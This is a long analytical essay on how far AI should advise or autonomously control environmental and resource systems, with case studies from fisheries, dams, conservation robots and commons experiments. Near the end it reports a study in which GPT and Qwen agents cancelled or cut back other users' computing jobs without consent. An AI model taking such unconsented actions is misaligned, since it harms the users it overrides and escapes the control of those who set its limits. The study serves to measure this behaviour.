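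The third premise is weaker than it looks. With six hours' warning of a storm, the engineer can approve a plan to lower the basin before the rain starts, or a conditional order to open the gate halfway if the water passes a certain mark. The controller then has to decide on its own only in cases that nobody foresaw. A float valve also acts faster than any engineer, and it contains no AI. Speed is a reason to automate, but whether a learned controller does better than a simple automatic one has to be measured in working water and power systems.

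*Towards new ecologies of automation* (Lockhart, Marvin and While, 2023) describes a drone that an industry and research partnership tested in Nevada in 2016. It monitored the weather as it flew and could release cloud-seeding material directly into suitable clouds, which older methods have trouble targeting. Because clouds move on, there is a plausible case for letting the drone choose which ones to seed. But acting quickly is only worthwhile if seeding works, and people still disagree about how well it does.

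### Complexity

Chapman and colleagues base their technical case on complexity, which programmes reduce to keep their calculations manageable. Migratory shorebird numbers on Delaware Bay, in the eastern United States, fell steeply after the harvest of horseshoe crabs increased in the 1990s. Scientists proposed an adaptive framework for the harvest that covered several species but compared only two models of how crabs and birds interact. Chapman and colleagues observe that programmes that add realism to each model often have to cut the number of rival models they can learn about.

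Managers commonly fill the gap with rules of thumb. These can account for things no model contains, such as a quota of zero being politically impossible, but people cannot work the growing stream of sensor data into them. Some researchers have turned to early-warning methods, which classify whether a system is close to a tipping point. A manager who receives a warning still has to decide what to do, and Chapman and colleagues cite evidence that informal methods are poor at planning sequences of decisions.

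The proposed remedy is model-free reinforcement learning, which would matter most when the models are non-identifiable, meaning the available data fit several of them equally well. This is the case with the two salmon curves for the Fraser River, where a manager still has to set a quota this year.

Learning a decision rule can also require far fewer values than learning a model. For a system with 1,000 possible states and 10 possible actions, a full model needs a probability for every combination of present state, action and next state, or 10 million numbers (1,000 × 10 × 1,000). A decision rule needs one action for each state, or 1,000 entries.

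For the salmon, developers could run simulations with the first curve, the second and curves in between, and score each decision rule on all of them. A rule that did well under only one curve would score badly overall. The program might end up with a rule that lets many fish spawn after strong returns and cuts the catch quickly after weak ones, without determining which curve is true.

Developers still have to decide how much to trust each model, however. If nine simulations in ten use the first curve, training will favour rules that suit that curve, so the developers have in effect given that model a weight of 0.9. Some robust methods train for the worst case instead, but the resulting rule may give up a good deal of catch to guard against an unlikely curve. And if the real river resembles none of the simulations, a high score in training is little evidence that the rule will work.

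The successes that Chapman and colleagues cite for such methods include a program that learned 49 Atari video games with the same settings and played most of them about as well as a professional. Another program steered a high-altitude balloon over the Pacific for 39 days, using 1,083 wind variables and 16 others to decide whether to rise, sink or stay level. It was scored on staying near a weather station. The balloon is the better comparison for climate and resource management, because its operators had sparse wind data and could not control the weather. But the program had a simple score and got feedback quickly. Even at one decision an hour, it would have made 936 decisions in 39 days, while an agency that sets an annual quota makes one decision a year.

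Fisheries and river programmes would therefore depend on simulators, and Chapman and colleagues are frank about the difficulties:

- Most large ecological simulators still omit many of the processes involved.
- Few ecosystems have records like those of hospitals, where researchers have used past cases to learn treatment rules.

- Non-stationarity remains a hard problem for both computer science and ecology, and they do not expect reinforcement learning to overcome it readily.

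*The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation* adds that people and ecosystems affect each other in ways that are difficult to model. A fishery simulator, for example, would have to include how both skippers and fish respond to the quota. AI has improved a great deal since Chapman and colleagues wrote in 2023, and stronger systems may help to build better simulators, but they can't shorten the time it takes to collect long-term data, such as thirty years of river measurements. Chapman and colleagues claim only that reinforcement learning "might outperform" both human rules of thumb and model-based methods in complex settings. They reviewed other people's work and did not test this on a managed ecosystem.

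If they are right, a machine should compute the decision rule, but officials could still carry it out. An agency could train a rule on a thousand variables, test it, and have officials look up its recommendation once a year. Complexity is a reason for autonomy only if the rule also requires too many decisions for officials to approve in time, or if officials cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Chapman and colleagues imagine replacing the single duck quota with closures that vary by place and time. If hundreds of wetlands needed a new decision every morning, waiting for approval would cause delays, and the argument from speed would apply. If officials could not judge the recommendations, their approval would add nothing, but they also could not tell when the controller was failing. That is a reason for narrow limits and long trials before it gets any authority.

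### Commitment

The argument from commitment concerns officials' incentives. It depends on three assumptions: a rule agreed in advance usually gives better results than decisions made under pressure, pressure has an effect because officials are free to depart from the rule, and having a machine carry out the rule would remove that freedom.

In a hypothetical fishery, cutting the catch by 10 units this year would raise it by 4 units in each of the following five years, a net gain of 10 units over six years. A minister who expects to be in office for two years sees a loss of 10 and a gain of 4, and postpones the cut. The next minister makes the same calculation and also postpones it. Ten years earlier, when neither knew who would be in office to take the blame, both might gladly have signed a rule that made the cut automatic.

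Chapman and colleagues list "goal slippage", turnover among managers and unequal political influence among the risks of leaving adaptive management to informal judgement. In Walters's meetings, people similarly set aside estimates they did not like. But Chapman and colleagues also argue that when managers depart from a model's recommendation, it is often because the model has left out something real. A machine that prevents overrides made out of weakness also prevents those based on knowledge. To know whether committing to a rule helps, an agency would have to record its overrides and compare their results with those the rule would have produced.

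None of this requires AI. The general duck-hunting frameworks have had no recommended departure since 1995, with people making every decision, and many fisheries use harvest control rules for the same purpose. The procedure for changing the rule binds the officials, so a minister who can have a controller quietly retrained, or switched off for the season, has more freedom than one who must publish a new regulation and take comments on it. Handing the rule to software therefore strengthens a commitment only if the law also restricts who may change the software's objective, limits and training data.

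The argument from commitment also conflicts with the argument from complexity. A controller that keeps learning in use may follow a different rule next year from the one people agreed to, and the skippers who accepted it would have reason to feel cheated. But a fixed rule may become obsolete as a river warms. An obvious compromise is to fix the rule for a set number of years and then review it, which leaves later decisions free to differ from earlier ones, as adaptive management requires. The argument from commitment therefore supports automating recurrent decisions with a known temptation, such as catch limits and minimum river flows, but it doesn't support a system that rewrites its own rule. It also favours a rule simple enough for everyone to see whether the agency has kept to it.

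### Coverage

Many places get little management because sending people there is too expensive, too slow or too dangerous. The argument from coverage is that AI should have more authority to act in these places, because machines can do the work but cannot feasibly wait for someone to approve each action, and because imperfect management by machine is better than what would happen without it.

Lockhart and colleagues give several examples. Conservationists have tested an underwater robot called COTSbot on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, where divers inject crown-of-thorns starfish to stop them eating the coral. The robot recognises the starfish by machine vision and poisons them. Elsewhere, drones lay rat poison in hard-to-reach places. In Juazeiro, Brazil, a disease-control programme developed a drone that releases sterile male mosquitoes, which compete with wild males and so reduce breeding.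 Its developers estimated that releasing the mosquitoes by drone instead of from the ground could cut the operating cost from $20 a hectare to $1.

The mosquito figures are the strongest evidence here, but they support delegating only the release of the insects. The saving comes from covering more ground with fewer staff and release sites. Health officials can still decide which districts to treat, when, and with how many insects, while the drone can release them automatically along a route that someone has approved.

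The reef robot needs more authority because it works alone underwater, where no one can confirm every starfish, so it must decide which animals to kill. Operators can limit this authority by requiring high confidence before each injection, capping injections per trip and checking stored images afterwards. Whether to cull starfish at all is a separate decision, and the robot's distance from its operators is no reason to delegate it. In Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on automated conservation, the ecologist Erle Ellis points out that the crown-of-thorns is a native species with occasional population outbreaks, and calls the prospect of automatically killing many animals to protect nature "a little disturbing".

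The last premise, that a machine is better than nothing, also needs checking case by case. Companies offer to replant forests by dropping seeds from drones, but Lockhart and colleagues find limited evidence that this works. Their survey draws on company websites and online articles as well as academic research, and they warn that the field is full of hype. Sometimes there are also alternatives other than doing nothing. Lockhart and colleagues observe that robot pollinators would help sustain the kind of intensive farming that did much to destroy wild insects. Changing that farming is another option. Similarly, an agency that compares using a robot on a reef with doing nothing may overlook the options of sending more divers or dealing with whatever is damaging the coral.

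### Wild places without people

In *Designing Autonomy*, Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017) note that keeping a place wild increasingly takes intensive human intervention. Conservationists breed species that people have nearly wiped out, kill species that people have introduced, and clean up pollution. According to Ellis, even well-meaning managers tend to "over-curate" such places until everything conforms to what some human culture considers important.

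From this they develop a thought experiment, the "wildness creator", a deep-learning system that controls equipment on a site, senses and alters the environment, and strengthens nonhuman influences while countering every human one. According to Fioretti's summary in *Automatic Wildness Creators?* (2020), the system would cancel traffic noise, block artificial light, filter pollutants and remove litter. It would also hide its own work, so that visitors saw a landscape apparently free of human influence. People would design the first version, but the system would then learn its own methods, and eventually nobody would be able to understand them.

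One argument for giving AI more authority is that freedom from human influence is valuable, that human managers impose their preferences even when they try to withdraw, and that a machine could learn to manage a place without imposing them. Ellis took encouragement from AlphaGo, which beat the best Go players with moves no human would have made. A learning system might likewise find ways to protect nature that no one has thought of.

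The comparison shows that the reasoning is weakest on the choice of goal. AlphaGo found new ways to win a game whose rules already defined winning, but a wildness creator would need some measure of success, and conservationists disagree about what it should be. Galaz and Mouazen (2017) made this objection in *“New Wilderness” Requires Algorithmic Transparency*, a letter to the journal that had published the proposal. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy*, a commentary on the exchange, reports their point that choosing among conservation goals always involves values. Some people want to save rare species, others to keep common ones abundant, and others to preserve a particular community of plants and animals. Even if the goal is to remove human influence, someone has to specify whether a meadow that herders have grazed for a thousand years counts as a human influence, and whether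 to resist or accept species that a warming climate has driven north.

Galaz and Mouazen's main demand, stated in their title, is transparency, which is hard to reconcile with the wildness creator. A system could hide its pumps and filters from hikers and still keep a full log for inspectors. But if its strategies are beyond human understanding, inspectors could read what it did without being able to judge it. Inhabiting the Anthropocene asks what would happen if one species became very abundant. Could the system kill some of the animals or reduce their fertility? The proposal does not specify the system's goal or constraints, whereas a driverless car has a destination and a highway code. Some animals or plants might even evolve ways to trigger the system into improving their own habitat.

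Ellis, Cantrell and Martin (2017) replied to Galaz and Mouazen in the same issue of the journal with *Transparency and Control of Autonomous Wildness*. They had already distanced themselves from any plan to build a wildness creator. Cantrell told Nextgov that their proposal was partly tongue-in-cheek: "We make this proposition and immediately pull back." They do not claim that wildness creators will ever be technically, financially or politically possible at a meaningful scale. Harvard GSD, the design school where Cantrell taught, describes the proposal as a way to deepen discussion of the ethics. Martin concluded that people cannot remove themselves from nature and should think carefully about how to live alongside other species.

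The wildness creator is the most autonomous system in this debate, but none of its inventors advocates it, and critics have questioned whether its purpose makes sense. Eric Higgs, who studies ecology and philosophy at the University of Victoria, told Nextgov that protecting nature depends on people who care for their land, and that the wildness creator is "a denial of that". Fioretti objects that people could pollute as they liked and leave the machine to clean up. Wynne-Jones and colleagues ask a similar question about rewilding in general, which is whether it gives other species real autonomy or amounts to "controlled decontrolling".

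Despite these objections, a more limited case can be made for using machines to reduce human presence on a site, while the aim and what the machines may do to living creatures remain public decisions. If a park's managers have decided to remove an invasive plant, a robot that pulls it up may disturb nesting birds less than a crew of twenty. Sensors can replace some visits, and an automatic barrier can keep out noise or light.

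### Farms, cities and damaged land

Rillig, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmically-controlled ecosystems and biodiversity*, expect that most natural and semi-natural ecosystems will not come under significant machine control in the foreseeable future. They think such control is most likely on farms and in cities, where people already control a great deal and robots are already at work. They also mention microbial communities that biotechnologists assemble for a purpose, and badly polluted or degraded land, where algorithms might choose which species to plant and swarms of robots might help restore the site.

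They define an algorithmically controlled ecosystem as one that meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that machines or algorithms control at least one key process or property, such as plant growth or biodiversity. The second is that the ecosystem physically contains robots or organisms with built-in machine interfaces. They treat this as a matter of degree. The definition is useful for tracking how much machinery is entering ecosystems, but it does not measure how much authority the machines have. A field with one remotely driven weeding robot meets the second condition even if the farmer makes every decision. A fishery where a formula sets the quota directly arguably meets the first, even if it contains no robots.

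Rillig and colleagues see several possible benefits. Closer control could make harvests more reliable. Detailed sensing could give early warning of pollution and disease, and might help farmers balance yield against soil health and water quality. Robots could remove invasive species, plant local ones and repair habitats. These are expectations, since the paper briefly discusses opportunities and research needs and presents no trials.

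Some of the risks that Rillig and colleagues list would extend beyond the site. Malfunctioning robots could affect neighbouring ecosystems, and an automated area might attract animals from the surrounding region and then fail to sustain them. Cyberattacks could do damage on an unknown scale. Abandoned machines would become electronic waste, and local people might lose ecological knowledge they no longer used. A company could also deploy a proprietary algorithm that it had trained for a purpose other than biodiversity. Rillig and colleagues do not know whether an ecosystem's behaviour would change suddenly if the degree of machine control passed a tipping point. They suggest studying unintended effects in sealed experimental ecosystems, which exchange energy but no matter with their surroundings.

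These risks affect how to set operating limits. At the storm basin, engineers can measure the water level that the controller must not exceed. On restored land, the worst result may be the slow loss of a species that no sensor was tracking, or damage to a neighbour's land that the controller does not monitor. Limits on outcomes would then take effect too late or not at all, so the agency would have to limit the actions themselves, for instance by capping how many plants a robot may remove in a season, and keep surveying the neighbour's land.

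## The case that both uses move political choices to system builders

Critics of both decision support and autonomous control argue that whoever defines the system's states, actions and objective has already made part of the decision, whether the software recommends an action or carries it out. For example, a cap on how many plants a robot may remove protects only the plants that somebody thought to include, and a survey finds only the changes that somebody chose to look for.

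This objection still applies when an official makes the final choice, though less strongly than it does to autonomous control. Suppose a river authority's software ranks three dam releases by how much electricity they generate and how many fish survive. None of the three is timed to suit people who swim in the river, and the ranking doesn't account for swimming. A duty engineer who knows about the swimmers can choose a release that isn't on the list, but an autonomous controller limited to those three can't.

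### Who defines the problem

Chapman and colleagues call this work "world-making". However many variables a program can handle, someone still has to select them. In their duck harvest example, a new model could add land use, climate shifts and extreme weather to the duck count, which would change the best quota even if the set of permitted quotas stayed the same. The quota then affects the ducks, so the designer's choice of variables helps shape the real marsh. A model that includes wetland drainage can trace a bad year to farming as well as hunting, but if it can only set a harvest quota, hunters still bear the whole burden of the remedy.

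Chapman and colleagues also expect a change in who does the defining, which they call "shifting stakeholders". Government agencies maintain most of the algorithms now used in adaptive management. Deep reinforcement learning requires expertise and computing power that large technology companies have and most wildlife agencies lack. These companies could therefore become new participants in environmental regulation, and their financial interests might influence the design.

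The claim about world-making holds for any formal method, because writing down an objective always requires a value judgement. The claim that companies take over the work needs separate support, because it depends on how agencies hire staff and write contracts. Chapman and colleagues point to the industry's wide involvement in environmental AI, but they do not describe an agency that lost control of its objectives in this way.

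### The Tallapoosa River

R.L. Harris Dam is a large, privately owned hydropower dam on the Tallapoosa River in Alabama. *Adaptive Management of Flows from R.L. Harris Dam (Tallapoosa River, Alabama)* (Irwin, 2019) describes how people with an interest in the river met for two days in 2003 to set objectives. They formed a governing board and developed a decision model, and the dam's operation changed as a result. Scientists monitored the river every year from 2005 to 2016 and fed the data into the model.

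The formal model assigned one of four flow regimes to each of three states, so it allowed only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 decision rules. The optimisation could choose only from those 64 ways of running the river.

The turbines draw water from deep in the reservoir, which cools the river while the dam is generating (Irwin and Nichols 2014). A different flow regime can change when the cold water arrives and how much arrives, but a list of only flow regimes leaves out changing the depth from which the dam takes its water. Irwin reports that after more than a decade, some stakeholders were disappointed by how fish and invertebrates had responded. They still did not know which management would give animals suitable flows and temperatures and give boaters enough usable days.

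Chapman and colleagues ask whether a more realistic model would have captured these trade-offs better. It might have, but the disappointing results do not prove it, because the fish may have needed larger flow changes than anyone was prepared to make. The dispute then moved to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which began relicensing the dam in 2018. According to Alabama Rivers Alliance's *ARA and SELC submit comments for the R.L. Harris Dam relicensing* (2025), river groups were still asking the commission for better flows, cleaner water, easier access for recreation and adaptive management.

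Scientists and stakeholders, not a technology company, made the simplification together, partly because the calculation would otherwise have been too large. Irwin, Kathryn and Kennedy (2009), in *Engaging stakeholders for adaptive management using structured decision analysis*, add that the modelling software was visual, so participants could see how it represented their interests. The Tallapoosa case is good evidence that a formal model narrows the choices, but it gives little support to the claim that this narrowing transfers power to outsiders.

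### Fewer options and fewer voices

Machen and Pearce (2025) make the broadest version of the case in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*. They expect AI to narrow the range of policies under discussion, reduce the variety of people who can contribute, and make it harder to hold anyone to account.

Machen and Pearce's argument about options starts from the fact that people disagree about what climate policy is for. An optimiser finds the best answer to one statement of the problem. If officials present that answer as the technical solution, they cut short what the political theorist Chantal Mouffe calls "agonism", a struggle between opponents who accept each other's positions as legitimate. Machen and Pearce worry most that options will disappear before any public debate begins. Officials already use integrated assessment models, which combine climate and economic projections,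 to help decide which places to adapt and which to abandon. Critics have found that such models treat flood risk unevenly by race and vulnerability. An AI system built on them could inherit the same assumptions. For instance, if a model measures flood damage by property value, a wall around an expensive district will appear to prevent more damage than one around a poor district with more people.

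Machen and Pearce report from their own observation that as integrated assessment models entered policy, modellers and statisticians gained influence that atmospheric physicists and field ecologists had once had. AI could take this shift further. A chatbot that answers questions about climate reports gives the public easier access to the science, but it doesn't give them a part in decisions.

Machen and Pearce make their point about accountability by comparing AI with emergency powers. In a declared emergency, one publicly known body usually takes extra powers for a limited time. When AI gradually becomes part of routine administration, responsibility is spread over many developers, suppliers and officials, and the arrangement has no end date. The software can also direct attention away from the causes of a problem. Forecasters now use machine learning to predict conflicts over water 12 months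 ahead, which marks certain places as trouble spots. Machen and Pearce fear that officials will manage those places without asking who caused the water shortage.

Most of these concerns are predictions. Machen and Pearce reason from other fields and do not document a climate decision in which AI removed an option that people wanted. One of their examples also supports both sides. In 2020 the UK government cancelled exams and used a statistical model to set school-leavers' grades. Students protested against "the algorithm", and the government gave way. The model caused the harm that critics fear, but the public identified the cause within days, which is harder when hundreds of teachers or officials each make undocumented judgements.

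Machen and Pearce do not call for a ban. They want a "bounded" use of AI, and make four proposals:

- Develop AI for particular domains, and treat it as one source of knowledge among many.
- Submit its findings to debate among experts and the public, in which people may reject the framing as well as the answer.
- Let both groups deliberate over the values inside the system while it is still possible to change them.
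- Give proper weight to knowledge that is hard to quantify.

A river authority that adopted all four proposals would still have to decide how much water to release on Monday, and the proposals do not specify who decides if the debate ends in disagreement. They suit the yearly revision of a decision rule better than its daily use.

### Knowledge that does not fit the data

The fourth proposal responds to the more specific complaint that AI systems disregard what local and Indigenous people know. CASTAC's *AI, Climate Adaptation, and Epistemic Injustice*, an article on an anthropology blog, applies two ideas from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Testimonial injustice occurs when people give someone's word less credit because of prejudice about who that person is. Hermeneutic injustice occurs when a group lacks the shared concepts to make sense of its own experience or explain it to others.

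Software can produce a similar result without anyone being prejudiced. Machen and Pearce mention precision farming, which uses sensors and algorithms to manage fields in fine detail. Suppose a farming family leaves a wet corner uncultivated because, over generations, they have seen that it protects the rest of the field in a drought. The dataset includes yields and carbon but not the corner's effect in a dry year, so the objective assigns no value to the practice and the optimiser recommends ploughing the corner. The family could object, but they would be answering a numerical estimate with an account of their experience.

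Public agencies face the same difficulty. For the long-term plan for Glen Canyon Dam, USGS's *Decision analysis to support development of the Glen Canyon Dam* (2015) describes 18 performance measures that covered 8 of the 12 resource goals. Managers can consider the other four goals separately, but a program that ranked plans only by the 18 measures would give those four no weight.

One harm CASTAC cites is that risk mapping in Brazil led disproportionately to the clearance of favelas. It also warns that tools like ViEWS, a Swedish system that forecasts violence in Africa up to 36 months ahead, may leave communities dependent on outsiders' assessments of the risks they face. The favela case concerns mapping and planning more than AI, which suggests that the problem predates AI and that better software alone would not solve it.

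Adding the missing knowledge to the dataset may not solve the problem either. Machen and Pearce point out that digital monitoring can help Indigenous communities show how they use their territory, but it also lets others watch and police them. A community may reasonably want its knowledge to influence a decision without handing over the records. It would then need a seat on the body that decides, because contributing data does not give it the power to refuse a plan.

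### Three releases and one weight

The critics' claim is easiest to test in a case where everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the river authority can choose among three water releases, each scored from 0 to 100 for energy and for fish. Release A scores 100 for energy and 40 for fish, B scores 80 and 70, and C scores 50 and 90. The software multiplies the energy score by a weight *w*, multiplies the fish score by 1 − *w*, and adds the results.

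| Weight on energy | A (100, 40) | B (80, 70) | C (50, 90) | Best release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 82 | 77 | 62 | A |
| 0.5 | 70 | 75 | 70 | B |
| 0.2 | 52 | 72 | 82 | C |

A is best for any weight above 0.6, B between 0.4 and 0.6, and C below 0.4. Data still matter, because if a survey showed that A deserved 55 for fish, A would beat B at equal weights, by 77.5 to 75. But a survey of fish can't establish how much electricity a healthy fish population is worth. A survey of people could find out what they think, but someone would have to decide which people to ask and how to combine their answers.

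Even with equal weights, the choice of scale can change which release ranks first. Suppose an analyst measures fish against the undammed river, and every fish score halves, to 20, 35 and 45. The equally weighted totals are now 60 for A, 57.5 for B and 47.5 for C. The best release has changed from B to A, although the river, the fish and the stated weights are the same.

Adding up weighted scores is also a choice, and it can rule out a release before anyone has discussed the weights. If a fourth release, D, scored 65 for energy and 76 for fish, none of the others would beat it on both scores. But no weight would give D the highest total, because B beats it whenever *w* is above about 0.29 and C beats it whenever *w* is below about 0.48. A board that wanted a fish score of at least 75, and then as much energy as possible, would choose D.

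USGS's *Rapid Structured Decision Making for Hypomesus Transpacificus (Delta Smelt)* (2025) describes an analysis of how much water in California to release for the delta smelt, a small endangered fish, and how much to keep for farms, cities and salmon. Under a January 2025 executive order, the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal dam operator, had to maximise water deliveries. The analysis ran from mid-February to the end of March. Water contractors, government agencies and two environmental groups took part, but the state's fish and wildlife department declined. Participants identified 8 objectives and 11 alternatives, and the analysts ranked the alternatives using weights from four participants.

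The three alternatives that ranked highest did best on water exports and on keeping cold water in reserve for salmon, but they were the worst for the smelt. Giving the smelt enough weight would have moved them to the bottom without changing any of the predictions. The analysts used no AI to set the weights and, at the Bureau's direction, did not seek a consensus. They also report finding no strategy that could prevent the smelt's extinction, so giving it more weight would not have guaranteed its survival.

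### Can software find the weight?

Computer scientists have developed several methods for problems with no agreed objective. One of them, multi-objective reinforcement learning, can calculate a set of decision rules, each best for some balance of the aims, and show people the trade-offs between them. At the dam, the board would see that moving from A to B loses 20 points of energy and gains 30 for fish, while moving from B to C loses 30 and gains 20. The board could then argue with better information than a single recommendation would give it. It would still have to choose, and it would see only the aims that somebody had included. Displays also become harder to read as aims are added. The smelt analysis, with 8 objectives, had 28 pairs that could conflict.

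Inverse reinforcement learning uses a model of the system and a record of an expert's actions to infer the objective under which those actions would have been best. Suppose the dam's operators chose A every year for twenty years while B and C were available. The program could infer only that the weight on energy was at least 0.6, since any weight in that range leads to A. It would be wrong to treat this result as the operators' values if a power contract had forced them to choose A, or if they had never been told how the fish were doing. Chapman and colleagues suggest that the method can help align a program's rewards with people's values. But past decisions also reflect who had power at the time, and a program trained on them would perpetuate their influence.

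A third approach is to ask people directly. In *Reconciling top-down conservation priorities with bottom-up local needs*, Silvestro, Goria and Antonelli propose doing this for decisions about which land to protect. Their existing software, CAPTAIN, uses reinforcement learning to find conservation priorities from data on species, threats and costs. Under the proposal, CAPTAIN would draft a plan, and local and Indigenous communities and other stakeholders would respond to it in workshops and surveys. The program would then convert their responses into part of the reward and plan again. The cycle could repeat until the plan is satisfactory.

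One conversion they suggest is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns comparisons between pairs of plans into scores. If plans *i* and *j* have scores *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the probability that someone prefers *i* is

P(*i* over *j*) = e^*r*ᵢ / (e^*r*ᵢ + e^*r*ⱼ)

Suppose 90 townspeople prefer release A and 10 fishers prefer C. The model fits these answers with a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of A. If the organisers had invited 50 people from each group, the gap would have been zero, even though nobody had changed their mind. The invitation list therefore determines how much weight each group gets. The organisers could count each group equally, or give extra weight to people who depend on the river for food, but they would have to defend that choice themselves.

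Silvestro and colleagues also want language models to play the parts of villagers, officials and conservationists while developers calibrate the system. They acknowledge that this cannot replace real people, because a simulation lacks their authority. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure* notes that language models tend to produce flattened portrayals of marginalised groups, so even in calibration developers might tune the system to objections that such people would not make. Silvestro and colleagues have not yet tried their proposal with a community. It gives local people a way to change the plan, which most global maps of conservation priorities lack. But all three authors are affiliated with the company that shares the software's name, and the proposal leaves open who may declare a plan satisfactory.

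### Experiments on sharing a common resource

Each user of a fishery, forest or reservoir gains by taking more, but all of them lose if everyone does. A single weight for energy and fish leaves this problem out. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a learned rule could divide such a resource among real people.

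Groups of four played an online game with a shared pool that started at its maximum of 200 units. In each round an allocator gave every player part of the pool. Players kept as much as they liked and returned the rest, which grew by 40 per cent. The game ended if the pool emptied. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning on these virtual players to train an allocator that maximised the total players kept.

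In the first experiment, 160 groups played for up to 40 rounds under one of four allocators. Equal shares usually led to collapse, because players could take without giving back. Shares proportional to what each player had last returned sustained more pools, but a player who returned nothing got nothing from then on, and no game ended with all four players still taking part. A mixture of the two rules also produced low total gains. The learned allocator produced total gains about 150 per cent higher than the proportional rule, the best of the other three. It also reduced inequality, with a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone has the same) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The allocator had learned to share more equally when the pool was full. It had also learned to exclude players who returned nothing, but only for a few rounds, and then draw them back with a generous offer.

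The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour. Each player's allocation was

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (the player's share of the last round's returns), with *w* = (*R*/200)²²

*R* is the size of the pool. When the pool is full, *w* is 1 and everyone gets an equal share. At 190 units *w* is about 0.32, and at 100 it is practically zero, so returns alone determine the shares. In a second experiment, this simple rule matched the learned allocator's total gains with less inequality. After the researchers retrained the allocator on more human data, it produced higher total gains than the simple rule in a third experiment, but also more inequality. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand.

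The better allocator in the third experiment therefore depends on the objective. The neural network was better by the researchers' chosen measure, total gains, but a group that cared more about equality, or about having a rule it could follow, would have picked the simple rule. To study allocation from above, the game's designers also prevented players from talking, voting or punishing one another, all of which help real communities manage shared resources. Koster and colleagues see the method's promise in "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers". The simple rule is a good example, since people could adopt it without the network that inspired it.

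*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a newer problem, in which AI agents draw on the same reservoir or transmission line to serve their own users. Each agent acts sensibly for its user, but together they exhaust the resource unless somebody has made preserving it an explicit goal.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured a similar effect with recent language models in simulated workplaces. They compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team of agents, one for each user, in 77 scenarios across four settings, and usually ran each scenario 20 times. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the others, developers shared a queue for a software release, patients shared a full clinic calendar, and groups shared a food order or booking. The table gives average results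 for teams whose agents could message one another, first with Claude Opus 5 and then with Claude Sonnet 5.

| Setting and measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Release queue: value of merged changes, as a share of the best plan | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

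In the fourth setting, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. On the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from 4 agents to 16.

If an irrigation district decided to have one agent divide the water among all its farmers, the agent would have to rank their needs, so whoever instructed it would gain the power to set priorities. Paliskara and colleagues assigned the values of the jobs themselves. They found that using other values in the same order hardly changed which arrangement did better, but they did not test a different order, which is what farmers would fight over. Farmers would also have a reason to exaggerate their losses to the agent.

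The choice of model affected who got what. On the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Opus 5 also spread the results more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a district that picked its supplier on total yield might be choosing agents that take water from some farmers to give it to others, without having discussed it.

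One result offers a way to avoid both the waste and the concentration of power. In the release queue, the researchers told every agent the release manager's order of priority. Separate Opus 5 agents then did about as well as a team with a leader, which reached 97 per cent of the best plan and beat the single agent. Sonnet 5 agents did too when they were also told to drop the last item. The test covered only three scenarios and involved software changes rather than water. Still, it suggests that users can keep their own agents if a legitimate body has settled the priorities in public. Farmers in much of the western United States already have such an order, because older water rights take precedence in a shortage.

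### Hidden choices in human rules

Defenders of AI reply that people hid value judgements in their rules long before they used software. Silvestro and colleagues point out that governments have historically created protected areas with little or no local involvement. An engineer who always keeps a reservoir high in summer favours lakeside homeowners over fish downstream, and may never have thought of this as a choice. Opponents can't inspect priorities that exist only in the engineer's head, whereas a written objective at least gives them something to challenge.

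The smelt analysis supports this reply. The analysts published their objectives and results, so anyone can see that the favoured alternatives were the worst for the fish and ask why four sets of weights determined the ranking. On the Tallapoosa, participants could see their own interests in the model. If an official had chosen by instinct, people would have had much less to challenge.

However, the public can challenge a written objective only if they can read it, and the stated objective may be incomplete. Developers often use reward shaping, which adds smaller, earlier rewards because a program learns slowly when the real reward comes late. A dam controller whose objective is fish survival might earn extra rewards during training for keeping the flow steady. If the developers choose those rewards badly, the finished rule may favour steady flows even where fish need a flood. A public authority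 that published the objective but not the extra rewards would disclose only part of what the controller was trained to do.

People also need to know how much a change in the objective would matter. The river authority could publish its weights and the points at which changing them would change its recommendation. A fishing association facing release A would then know that raising the weight on fish from 0.3 to just over 0.4 would change the release to B. It could propose that change to the board, provided that the board, not the software's supplier, has the right to change the weight.

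## How automatic control has performed in buildings, greenhouses, water and power

Data-centre cooling involves far fewer disputes over goals than managing a river does. The owner wants to use as little electricity as possible without overheating the servers, and sensors measure electricity use and temperature every few minutes. Engineered systems like this are therefore a good place to test how well an AI controller performs when it can act on its own.

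### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended data centre cooling settings, which operators checked and applied by hand. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators learned from the recommendations, for instance to spread the cooling load over more machines, but applying them took too much effort and supervision. Google therefore let the program change the settings itself.

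When direct control began, the cooling systems used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than they had historically, and nine months later the improvement was about 30 per cent. Google had confined the program to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. The program also learned to use winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which surprised an operator.

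These figures compare results under the program with earlier results, so they may include the effects of other changes over the same period. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues criticised an earlier claim, that the 2016 recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40 per cent, for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Lazic and colleagues had themselves developed a cooling controller at Google.

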